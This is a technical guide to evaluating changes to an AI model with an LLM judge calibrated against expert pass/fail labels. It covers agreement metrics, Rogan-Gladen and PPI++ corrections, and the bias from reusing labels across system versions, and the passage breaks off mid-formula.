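# Measuring changes to an AI system with an LLM judge calibrated to expert labels: baselines, repeated runs and A/B comparisons

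## What the judge measures and how it is tied to expert labels

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores another AI system's answers using a fixed prompt and a written rubric. Teams use one because their systems change often and their experts have time to read only some of the answers. A change might be a new model from a supplier, a rewritten prompt, or an adjustment to the search step that feeds documents to the model, and after each one the team wants to know whether the answers got better. If the judge reproduces the experts' verdicts well enough, it can score the answers the experts don't read. From the judge's scores, the team computes a baseline, which is the measured quality of the current version, and then the difference between that version and a proposed one.

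### The target quantity

For example, a software company might have a documentation assistant. A customer types a question, a search step retrieves five passages from the product manual, and a language model writes an answer from them. The team has collected 200 test questions, and a support engineer who knows the product accepts or rejects each answer. The team is considering three changes: a new model, a rewritten prompt, and ten retrieved passages instead of five. Each fixed combination of model, prompt and retrieval settings is a system version. The current version and the three proposed ones produce 800 answers in total. Since a version can answer the same question differently on a second run, the team might run each version five times, which produces 4,000 answers, more than any support engineer will read for every round of changes.

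The team wants to measure the share of answers the expert would accept if she read them all. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) likewise estimate the probability that humans judge a response correct, assuming that humans either agree or settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. The share of answers the judge accepts is a different quantity because it depends on the judge's mistakes as well as on the assistant.

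For a proposed change the target is the difference between two such shares on the same questions. Suppose the expert would accept 160 of the 200 current answers. The rewritten prompt repairs 12 answers she used to reject and spoils 6 she used to accept. The share goes from 80% to 83%, and the difference is 3 points. (Whether her standards match what customers need is a separate matter, which no amount of agreement between judge and expert can settle.)

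### Scoring one answer or comparing two

The judge can score each answer on its own or pick the better of two answers to the same question. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* describes both formats, along with a variant in which the judge also gets a reference answer. It recommends pairwise comparison or pass/fail scoring as more reliable.

Only scoring each answer separately yields a baseline. A pairwise judge may prefer the new prompt's answer in 60% of comparisons with the old one, but that result is possible whether 95% or 30% of answers are acceptable under both prompts, because the judge picks a winner even when both answers are wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of judges grading students' mathematics, likewise describes pairwise comparison as suited to collecting preferences and separate scoring as suited to applications that need an absolute judgment. However, pass/fail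 scoring does not detect an improvement from adequate answers to excellent ones, because the share of accepted answers stays the same.

The evidence is mixed on whether pairwise judging is more reliable than scoring each answer separately. *SCAN* (2025) cites earlier studies in which pairwise judging typically gave more reliable results, but rejects it because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of versions: four versions make 6 pairs and ten make 45. Evaluators can avoid this growth by comparing every version with one fixed anchor, and Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer guidelines for choosing the anchor in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found evidence against the pairwise format. They added distractor features to answers, which a judge favours but which do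 not make the answer better, and pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for separate scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small OpenAI models named winners in pairs whose separate scores differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, and these differences were not statistically significant.

The team therefore needs separate pass/fail scores for the documentation assistant. It can also run a pairwise comparison, for instance when two versions tie on acceptance and someone still has to choose between them.

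### Building the judge

Hamel Husain's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* gives the most detailed practical recipe, drawing on his work with more than 30 companies. Husain tells teams to find the one principal domain expert whose judgment decides whether the product is good, and to have that expert mark each answer pass or fail and write a critique. He objects to 1–5 scales because the difference between a 3 and a 4 is unclear. The critique should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand, since it will later serve as an example in the judge's prompt. He starts with about 30 answers and adds more until no new kinds of failure appear.

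Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide from Google's browser team, calls for 30 to 50 labelled samples and recommends three experts over one. One expert is faster, but the judge inherits that person's biases. Two can reveal a disagreement, and three can settle it by majority vote. The difference from Husain matters less than it seems, because both approaches need stable labels. With several experts, the guide calls for a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.61 before work on the judge begins. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. With one expert, the guide suggests having that person relabel a random tenth of the answers a week later without looking at the earlier labels.

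Skipping this check can waste all the later work. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a benchmark of how language models give way under argument, two human annotators reached a kappa of only 0.395 on 30 shared items, while the judge's kappa with the humans on the same items was 0.405 to 0.469. Thirty items give only rough estimates, but when a judge already agrees with the annotators as well as they agree with each other, their labels can do little more to improve it. The remedy is to improve agreement among the annotators. *AI Evals*, an FAQ that Husain wrote with Shreya Shankar, recommends that annotators label the same examples independently, discuss their disagreements, add a rule or example to the rubric for each disputed kind of case, and then relabel the affected answers.

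The two guides disagree on when to write the rubric. Chrome's experts write it before they label anything. Husain and Shankar want reviewers to read answers first, because a checklist narrows what reviewers notice and because their idea of a good answer shifts as they read, which the FAQ calls "criteria drift". One example comes from Honeycomb, a software company where Husain built a judge for a feature that turns plain questions into database queries. Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter, found while reading the judge's critiques that he had been inconsistent on certain edge cases. For the documentation assistant, it makes sense to read answers, write the rubric, and then recheck the early labels. A correct answer that omits a version warning might pass in the first week and fail in the third, and a judge tuned on both verdicts would have no consistent rule to reproduce.

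To tune the judge, the team puts the rubric and a few critiqued examples into its prompt, runs it on labelled answers, reads each disagreement and edits the prompt. At Honeycomb, three rounds brought the judge to more than 90% agreement with Carter, on data where about half the answers were failures. *AI Evals* attributes persistent disagreement to missing context, vague instructions, or a single judge checking for too many kinds of error at once. For example, a judge that cannot read the relevant manual pages cannot catch a menu option that the documentation assistant invented. Software can do part of the editing, but Husain and Shankar advise inspecting some disagreements by hand first, because an optimiser cannot correct a bad label or supply a missing document.

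The last step is to test the judge on expert labels that were not used in any earlier step. Chrome's guide recommends 15 to 20 fresh samples for this test, which is too few. If the expert accepts 80% of answers, 20 samples contain about four bad ones, so the judge's verdict on one of them changes the measured share of bad answers it catches by about 25 percentage points.

### Why the labels need a three-way split

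Labels used to develop the judge cannot also be used to measure its errors, so the team divides its labelled answers into three sets. The tuning set supplies the examples in the judge's prompt. The team uses the validation set to compare drafts of the judge and read the cases where the judge and the experts disagree. It sets the calibration sample aside until the judge is final, then uses it to estimate the judge's errors.

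The validation set has to be separate because a judge can copy verdicts from its own prompt. People more often skip the third set, which is held out for a final test. Without it, they are likely to overstate the judge's agreement with the expert labels, because each time they keep a prompt edit that raised agreement on the validation set, some of the gain comes from the quirks of those particular answers. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They tuned a judge prompt on 540 hand-labelled texts, with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, and then tested it on 108 held-out texts. DeepSeek's weighted kappa (a version of kappa for graded scores) fell from 0.555 to 0.350. Kimi K3, which ran the same prompt but had not been used to tune it, stayed at 0.71. The researchers suspected overfitting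 and made Kimi their main judge.

Practice often falls short of this. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 of its 30 expert-labelled samples to optimise the judge automatically and the other 10 to check the result. Alignment on those 10 rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The optimised judge then scored all the remaining test questions, with no third set. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that LLM-judge tools rarely separate the data for aligning a judge from the data for validating it.

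Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend 100 to 200 labels per judge: 10 to 20% for the prompt, 40 to 45% for development and the rest for one final test. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) gives nearly the same split, 20/40/40. Husain and Shankar also prefer 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails in each of the two larger sets. A measurement team can add as many failures as it likes to the validation set, but the calibration sample has to be a random draw from the answers under test, or the team has to correct for the selection afterwards. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, corrects for the selection. One author labelled all 252 answers on which two judges disagreed and another 252 on which they agreed, and the study then weighted the two groups by how common each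 was.

The expert should also label the calibration sample without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which version wrote the answer. This rules out one of Chrome's time-saving methods, in which a language model drafts the labels and the experts correct them. That method may be acceptable for tuning, but in a calibration sample it would bias the expert towards a model's verdicts and make the measured agreement too high.

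Suppose the documentation team obtains 200 labels. It puts 20 in the tuning set and 80 in the validation set, all for answers to old customer questions. The other 100 are for a random sample of the assistant's answers to the test questions.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

"Calibrating" a judge can mean two things, and a team can do one without the other. The first is tuning, which means editing the judge until it agrees with people. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* uses the word in this sense when it advises using human feedback to calibrate automated scoring. The second is measurement. Lee and colleagues estimate how often the judge errs, using a calibration dataset of answers with both human and judge verdicts. As Arawjo explains, tuning tries to remove the judge's bias beforehand, while statistical calibration assumes that some bias will always remain and estimates it from a small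 labelled sample.

Without a calibration sample, even a heavily tuned judge has unknown error rates. A good sample lets a team measure those rates and correct for them, even if the judge is mediocre, with formulas such as the Rogan-Gladen correction. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses "calibration" in a narrower sense, to mean learning a map from a judge's raw scores to the human scale without changing the judge. For pass/fail verdicts, the main distinction is between calibration as tuning the judge and calibration as measuring its error rates.

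### Measuring agreement

Suppose the 100 answers in the calibration sample come out like this:

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers the judge accepts, here 76/80 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of truly bad answers it rejects, here 12/20 = 0.60. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, is their sum minus 1, here 0.55. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad, whether it accepts everything, rejects everything or decides at random.

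Percentage agreement is (76 + 12)/100 = 88%. Cohen's kappa corrects this for agreement expected by chance. Two raters who accept 80% and 84% of answers at random would both accept 0.80 × 0.84 of them and both reject 0.20 × 0.16, for a chance agreement of 0.704. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.88 − 0.704)/(1 − 0.704) = 0.59.

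(The names need care. *AI Evals* and the Chrome guide treat a failure as the "positive" case, so what they call the true positive rate is specificity here. J is the same either way.)

Percentage agreement can make a poor judge look accurate when most answers are good. In an example from Chrome's guide, a judge that passes everything scores 90% on data where 90% of answers pass. The next table compares the lenient judge above with a stricter judge and one that accepts everything, showing how often each agrees with the expert when 80% of answers are good and when 95% are.

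| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Agreement at 80% good | Agreement at 95% good | Kappa at 80% good | Kappa at 95% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 88% | 93% | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Strict | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 86% | 85% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80% | 95% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At 95% good answers, the judge that accepts everything has the highest agreement of the three, but its kappa is zero. However, kappa also depends on the share of good answers. The strict judge has the highest kappa in one column and the lenient judge has the highest in the other, although neither judge has changed. A team that improves its assistant would therefore see its judge's kappa change even if the judge stayed the same.

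Percentage agreement also doesn't show whether a judge errs by being too strict or too lenient. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, two judges agreed with a human on 91.4% and 90.0% of verdicts, but one tended to reject answers the human accepted and the other tended to accept answers the human rejected. They would therefore produce different baselines for the same system.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper mainly from Meta, that teams should choose judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Both measures rank judges in the same order. Their main reason is that if a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two versions, the difference it measures is, on average, the true difference multiplied by J. If a change raises the documentation assistant from 80% to 86%, the lenient judge would show an average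 gain of 3.3 points and the strict judge 4.5.

They support this with an example from Meta's own data, in which 83 of 1,000 answers violate a safety policy. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 harmless answers. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B has the higher accuracy, at 90% to A's 85%. It also scores higher on F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught, and on kappa, if calculated from these counts. A scores higher on J, at 0.61 to B's 0.49. The Chrome guide recommends F1 where both kinds of mistake matter, but Collot and colleagues have the better argument on this point, because F1 ignores correctly cleared answers and changes with the share of violations in the sample.

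They also ran 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models to rank. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of scenarios, against 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The advantage is real, though the set-up somewhat favours balanced accuracy. They drew each judge's error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than a coin flip, and they held those rates equal across the models under comparison. They list the assumption of equal rates as a limitation, and it is the assumption most likely to fail when a team swaps one model for another.

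J also does not account for noise. In another of their cases, 20% of answers are violations. Judge A catches 25% of the violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of the other answers, for a J of 0.225. Judge B catches 20% and wrongly flags none, for a J of 0.20. The authors prefer A. But A flags 7% of answers and B only 4%, so a single verdict from A is more variable (a standard deviation of 0.26 against 0.20). B's signal is stronger relative to that noise, so on separate samples B would need roughly a quarter fewer answers to detect the same small change. J is still a sound first filter and far better than percentage agreement, but the team should report sensitivity and specificity with it, and the number of answers used to estimate each. In the first table, specificity is based on 20 bad answers, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78.

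### What to freeze before recording a baseline

A baseline is only useful if the next measurement differs from it in nothing but the change under test. Before the documentation team writes down its first number, it should fix and record the following:

- The 200 test questions. *AI Evals* warns that scores may stop being comparable once the test set changes. New questions can go into a second set with its own baseline.
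- The judge's model and prompt, including the examples in the prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls randomness. The authors of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how far judges depend on the wording of their prompts, stored these settings with every one of their 31,194 judge calls, together with the exact model name the provider returned. That name matters because a provider can update a model behind an unchanged product label. Both Husain and the Chrome guide tell teams to repeat the alignment work when the judge's model changes.
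- The rubric and any reference answers. Rasa's *What your eval cannot tell you* describes test scenarios that contain copies of a company's policy text. If someone edits the policy and forgets the copies, the judge goes on marking answers against rules that no longer exist, and the tests stay green.
- The assistant's other settings: model version, prompt, temperature, number of passages, and a snapshot of the manual it searches. If the writers revise the manual in the week the team moves from five passages to ten, the comparison mixes the two changes.

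The team should also keep every answer it scores. If it later corrects the rubric or replaces the judge, it can rescore the old answers and recompute the baseline, which it couldn't do from a stored percentage alone.

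## Theory: how judge errors distort a baseline and a difference

With the settings frozen, the documentation team can run the judge on every answer and record the share it accepts, which is the judged rate. The difference between this rate and the share the expert would accept depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and on the assistant's actual quality.

### The judged rate

Let θ be the true rate, meaning the share of answers the expert would accept, and let p be the judged rate. A share θ of the answers is good, and the judge accepts a fraction of those equal to its sensitivity. The remaining 1 − θ is bad, and the judge wrongly accepts a fraction of those equal to 1 − specificity. Therefore

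p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

and collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = J × θ + (1 − specificity).

The judged rate increases linearly with θ, with slope J. At θ = 0 it equals 1 − specificity, because every answer is wrong and the judge still accepts that share of them.

Lee and colleagues use a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 as their main example, so J is 0.6. If the true rate is 60%, this judge accepts 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.30 = 66% of the answers. Its two kinds of mistake cancel at only one true rate, (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity), which here is 75%. The judged rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. If an assistant's true rate rose from 60% to 90%, its judged rate would rise only from 66% to 84%.

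Now suppose a new version raises the true rate from 60% to 70%. The judged rate goes from 66% to 72%, so a gain of 10 points reads as 6. The constant 1 − specificity drops out when one judged rate is subtracted from the other, which leaves

judged difference = J × true difference.

Collot and colleagues relied on this result when they argued for choosing judges by J. As long as J is positive and the judge makes the same errors on both versions, the measured difference between them shrinks but keeps its sign. The team can still trust the direction, although a smaller difference is harder to tell from noise.

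### What happens when the errors differ between versions

Suppose the old and new versions both answer correctly 60% of the time, but the new version's wrong answers are more fluent and the judge catches fewer of them. The judge's specificity is 0.7 on the old version and 0.6 on the new one, and its sensitivity is 0.9 on both. It therefore accepts 66% of the old answers and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of the new ones, so the measured rate rises by 4 points although the true rate has not changed.

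In general, for an old version A and a new version B,

p(B) − p(A) = J(A) × [θ(B) − θ(A)] + θ(B) × (change in sensitivity) − [1 − θ(B)] × (change in specificity).

The first term is the shrunken true difference. The other two come from unequal judge error, and they don't depend on whether the system improved. In the example they add 4 points, enough to turn any true loss smaller than 8 points into an apparent gain. A drop from 60% to 55% would appear as a rise from 66% to 67.5%. Unequal errors can also hide an improvement. If the new version writes terse answers, and the judge's sensitivity on them falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while its specificity stays at 0.7, a true rise from 60% to 70% appears as a fall from 66% to 65%.

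High agreement with the expert doesn't rule this out. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge with agreement rate r can have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. At 88% agreement, the judge could score one version 12 points too high and another 12 points too low, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the versions differ by more than 24 points. This is a worst case, and real judges usually make more similar errors across versions, but most changes to a prompt or a retrieval setting improve the score by a few points at best.

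Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which a judge reverses a whole ranking. A model answers a set of yes/no questions, and its answers become the key for marking better models, each of which gets right everything the judge gets right. A better model differs from the key only where the key is wrong, so it loses a mark for every extra question it answers correctly. Dorner and colleagues illustrated this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using GPT-4's answers as the key. They marked Claude Sonnet and artificial improvements of it, made by replacing some of its wrong answers with right ones. GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly, yet its key put the models badly out of order. The documentation judge would be in a similar position if it relied on its own knowledge of the product and the assistant's knowledge became better than the judge's.

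### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation for the judged rate to find the true rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J.

For the judge above, the formula gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.60. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges.

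In practice the team has to estimate all three inputs. It gets p from n judged answers, sensitivity from the m₁ good answers in the calibration sample, and specificity from the m₀ bad ones. To find the variance of the result, Lee and colleagues use the delta method, which multiplies the variance of each input by the square of the estimate's response to a small change in that input. A small error in p changes the estimate by 1/J times as much. For specificity the multiplier is (1 − θ)/J, and for sensitivity it is −θ/J. Writing Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, the variance is approximately

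[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J².

The judge's errors shrink true differences to J times their size, so the correction divides the observed difference by J. This also divides the sampling error by J, which multiplies the variance by 1/J². That factor is 2.8 at J = 0.6 and 25 at J = 0.2.

Suppose the team has expert labels for 200 randomly chosen answers and judge verdicts for 2,000 more. With a true rate of 60%, about 120 of the labelled answers are good and 80 are bad. The three terms in the square brackets are then 0.00011, 0.00042 and 0.00027. Dividing their sum by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.047. The judged answers contribute only about a seventh of the variance and the labels contribute the rest, so running the judge on 20,000 answers would lower the standard error only to 0.044.

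Lee and colleagues turn this into a 95% confidence interval with a small-sample adjustment. They add one accepted and one rejected answer to the counts for good answers, do the same for bad answers, and add about four answers, half of them accepted, to the judged set. (Without this, a judge that happened to make no mistakes on 20 bad answers would appear to have a specificity of exactly 1 with no uncertainty.) They recompute every quantity from the adjusted counts. The interval is then

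θ + d ± 1.96 × standard error, with d = 2 × 1.96² × [ θ × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − θ) × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ],

cut off at 0 and 1. The term d is a small shift of the centre.

The documentation team's calibration sample had 80 good and 20 bad answers, and its lenient judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. If that judge accepts 84% of 1,000 other answers, and the answers are treated as independent, the interval for the corrected baseline runs from about 68% to 92%. The 100 expert labels alone, with 80 acceptances, give a narrower interval of about 72% to 88%, so here the team would get a more precise baseline without the judge.

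A better allocation of labels helps a little. Lee and colleagues show that, when the judge's error rates are low, the interval is shortest at roughly

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)].

Their procedure labels a pilot of about 10 good and 10 bad answers, estimates the two error rates, and divides the remaining labels between good and bad answers according to this ratio. For the documentation team, this gives about 35 bad and 65 good answers, where a random draw gave 20 and 80, and lowers the standard error from 0.057 to 0.054. However, nobody knows which answers are bad until the expert has read them. The team might look for bad answers among those the judge rejected, but the judge has correctly identified all of these, so specificity would look too high. The team would have to weight the answers to undo the selection, or keep labelling at random until it had enough of each kind.

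The correction removes the bias. Lee and colleagues simulated the procedure with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, repeating it 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. Their interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. An interval around the raw judged rate almost always missed it, except near the true rates where the judge's mistakes cancel out.

### Prediction-powered inference

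The Rogan-Gladen correction ignores one useful fact. When the expert accepts 120 of 200 randomly chosen answers, that is already a direct estimate of the true rate, but the formula uses those labels only to work out how the judge errs. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the direct estimate as well. Let y be the share of the calibration sample that the expert accepts, p(cal) the share of the same sample that the judge accepts, and p(test) the share of the large judged set that the judge accepts. The PPI estimate is

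θ = p(test) + [ y − p(cal) ].

The bracket measures how far the judge is off on average, and adding it removes the bias without needing the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the expert accepts 62% of the calibration sample, and the judge accepts 68% of it and 66% of the large set. The judge's acceptance rate on the calibration sample is 6 points too high, so the estimate for the large set is 66% − 6 points = 60%.

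*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ for the judge:

θ = y + λ × [ p(test) − p(cal) ].

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 gives the labels alone. In the example, the judge accepts fewer answers in the large set than in the calibration sample, which suggests that the expert happened to draw slightly better answers than average. PPI++ therefore lowers the expert's 62%, by an amount that depends on how informative the judge is. With λ = 0.58 the estimate is 60.8%. Because the calibration sample is a random draw, the bracket averages out to zero, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The weight affects only the variance, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write out for pass/fail verdicts. With m labels in total it is

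θ(1 − θ)/m + λ² × p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m) − 2λ × θ(1 − θ) × J/m.

The first term is the variance of the labels alone. The second is the noise that the judge's verdicts bring in, and the last is the reduction that comes from their correlation with the expert's. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = n/(n + m) × θ(1 − θ) × J / [ p(1 − p) ].

The weight is n/(n + m) times the difference between the chances that an accepted answer and a rejected answer are good. For the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, those chances are 82% and 18%, a difference of 0.64. With 2,000 judged answers and 200 labels, the weight is 0.58.

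This also explains why PPI++ still works with a poor judge. Its weight has J in the numerator, so as the judge approaches guessing, both J and the weight go to zero and the estimate uses only the expert labels. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so its variance grows without limit.

Plain PPI has no such protection, because it fixes the weight λ at 1. The variance is quadratic in λ, so a weight of 1 gives a lower variance than a weight of 0 only if the best weight is above one half. The next table gives the standard errors for three judges at a true rate of 60%, with 200 random labels and 2,000 further judged answers.

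| Sensitivity / specificity | J | Rogan-Gladen | Labels alone | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.032 |
| 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.047 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

With the middle judge, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than the labels it uses. Once sensitivity and specificity reach 0.95 it is clearly more precise. If the two are equal, the crossover at this true rate comes at about 0.87. With unlimited judged answers, Lee and colleagues show that the correction wins when

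q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² ≤ θ(1 − θ),

where q is the common value of sensitivity and specificity. The right-hand side is largest at a true rate of 50%, where q has to be at least 0.854. At a true rate of 80% it has to be 0.89, and at 95% it has to be 0.96, so the better the assistant gets, the better the judge has to be. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, Lee and colleagues found no judge good enough to pass this test, although stronger judges came closer.

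The advantage of PPI++ over the labels alone also has limits. The team has to estimate λ from the same small sample, and *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that PPI++ is guaranteed to do no worse than the labels only as samples grow large. The same paper warns that a judge's quality is rarely uniform. If the documentation judge is reliable on installation questions and poor on troubleshooting, a single weight for both mixes good information with noise. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies PPI to AI evaluation also assumes that the choice of items to label doesn't depend on earlier results. A team that labels whatever looked suspicious last week breaks that assumption.

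### Efficiency or robustness

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance any standard estimator can reach with pass/fail verdicts. Two other methods reach the same variance. One replaces each verdict with the estimated chance that an answer with that verdict is good, and averages those chances. The other is maximum likelihood, which fits the true rate, sensitivity and specificity together. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a constrained form of maximum likelihood that also allows the judge's error rates to vary between groups of answers. For graded scores, if the expert's score doesn't rise in a straight line with the judge's, fitting a flexible curve between the two gives narrower intervals than PPI++.

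In their simulations, when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. For each pair of models, they used a random tenth of the votes as the calibration sample and repeated the split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen, making the Rogan-Gladen intervals too wide to be useful. In several cases, an interval around the judge's raw win rate never contained the true value.

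However, Chen and colleagues don't report results for the labels alone. Each calibration sample held between 41 and 49 votes, and for samples of that size the ordinary binomial formula gives 90% intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added nothing to the votes. The experiment is good evidence against Rogan-Gladen with a weak judge and a small sample, but it doesn't show that PPI++ saves labels in that situation.

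Lee and colleagues accept that other estimators can have lower variance, but they prefer Rogan-Gladen because it can remain valid when the calibration sample comes from a different population than the answers under test. Suppose the documentation team takes its labels from an old set of hard tickets on which the assistant's true rate is 50%, while the true rate on the test questions is 60%. Sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.7 on both sets, so J = 0.6. The labels alone then give an estimate that is 10 points too low on average. PPI corrects part of this error, leaving its estimate (1 − J) × 10 = 4 points too low. PPI++ with a weight of λ = 0.58 is (1 − λJ) × 10, or about 6.5 points, too low. Rogan-Gladen has no bias here because it never uses the share of good answers in the calibration sample, which is also why it is inefficient.

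This robustness covers only a change in the mix of good and bad answers. Hard tickets might also produce subtler mistakes that the judge misses more often, which would make the old specificity wrong for the new questions. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, correcting within each group, and averaging the results. This accounts only for differences the team has thought to measure, and it divides an already small sample. Chen and colleagues leave shifts between the calibration and test data to future work.

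PPI++ is the better method for a baseline, because the team can draw its calibration sample at random from the current version's own answers and so doesn't need the robustness. The disagreement matters more when the team has a new version but only has labels for the old one.

### Reusing one version's labels for another

A team that ships a change every week would like to label one sample and reuse it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, works out what this requires. If the team corrects both versions with the same sensitivity and specificity, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is

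[ p(B) − p(A) ] / J.

This is correct if the judge's errors are equal on both versions, since the judged difference is then J times the true one. If they are unequal, the division magnifies the error. In the example where specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6 on the new version, the false gain of 4 points becomes 4/0.6 = 6.7 points. The general formula for the bias is

[ θ(B) × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ(B)) × (change in specificity) ] / J(A).

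PPI++ does not avoid this problem. Suppose the team has labels only for version A and wants to estimate the true rate of version B from its judged rate. The PPI++ estimate would be the expert's rate on A plus λ × [ p(B) − p(A) ]. It is unbiased only if the second term equals θ(B) − θ(A) on average. If the judge's errors are the same on both versions, the judged difference is J × [ θ(B) − θ(A) ], so λ has to be 1/J. Fiedler shows that PPI++ with this weight is algebraically identical to Rogan-Gladen. Any method that recovers the difference from shared labels has to divide by J, which also magnifies unequal judge error.

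The confidence interval gives no warning. The squared standard error of the shared correction is approximately

(variance of the paired difference in verdicts) / (N × J²) + [ p(B) − p(A) ]² × (variance of J) / J⁴,

where N is the number of test cases and the variance of J is its sampling variance. The second term carries the uncertainty from the labels, and it nearly vanishes when the judged difference is small. Suppose the team runs both versions on 2,000 test cases and the judge's two verdicts differ on a fifth of them. With the 200 labels from before, the corrected gain is 6.7 points with a 95% interval of about 3 to 10. The true gain is zero. More test cases would make the interval narrower around the wrong number. Fiedler found a confident result in the wrong direction on real benchmark data too.

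He proposes two diagnostics to report with every comparison. The first is J for each version, since a low J makes every corrected estimate unstable. The second is the difference ΔJ = J(B) − J(A), with its confidence interval. If that interval excludes zero, the team shouldn't share labels between the versions.

A ΔJ near zero is necessary for sharing labels, but it is not enough. Suppose the judge becomes more lenient on the new version, so that sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.65. J stays at 0.60, so ΔJ is zero. But both changes make the judge accept more answers, and the judged rate rises by 5 points with no real improvement. The shared correction increases this to 8.3 points. The team should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

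The diagnostic is also imprecise at realistic sample sizes. In the example where specificity fell by 0.1, 200 labels on each version would give a 95% interval for ΔJ of roughly −0.27 to 0.07. Because the interval includes zero, the team could easily conclude that sharing labels was safe. Computing ΔJ also requires labels for the new version, which cancels much of the reduction in labeling that sharing was meant to provide. Fiedler acknowledges this, and suggests that a team can share labels for later comparisons once it has established that the judge is stable across a set of models. That is reasonable for small prompt edits but harder to defend for a new model, which may make different kinds of mistakes.

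If the team does label both versions, it no longer needs equal judge error. It can choose a random set of test cases, have the expert label both versions' answers to each, and apply PPI++ to the paired differences:

difference = d + λ × [ e(test) − e(cal) ].

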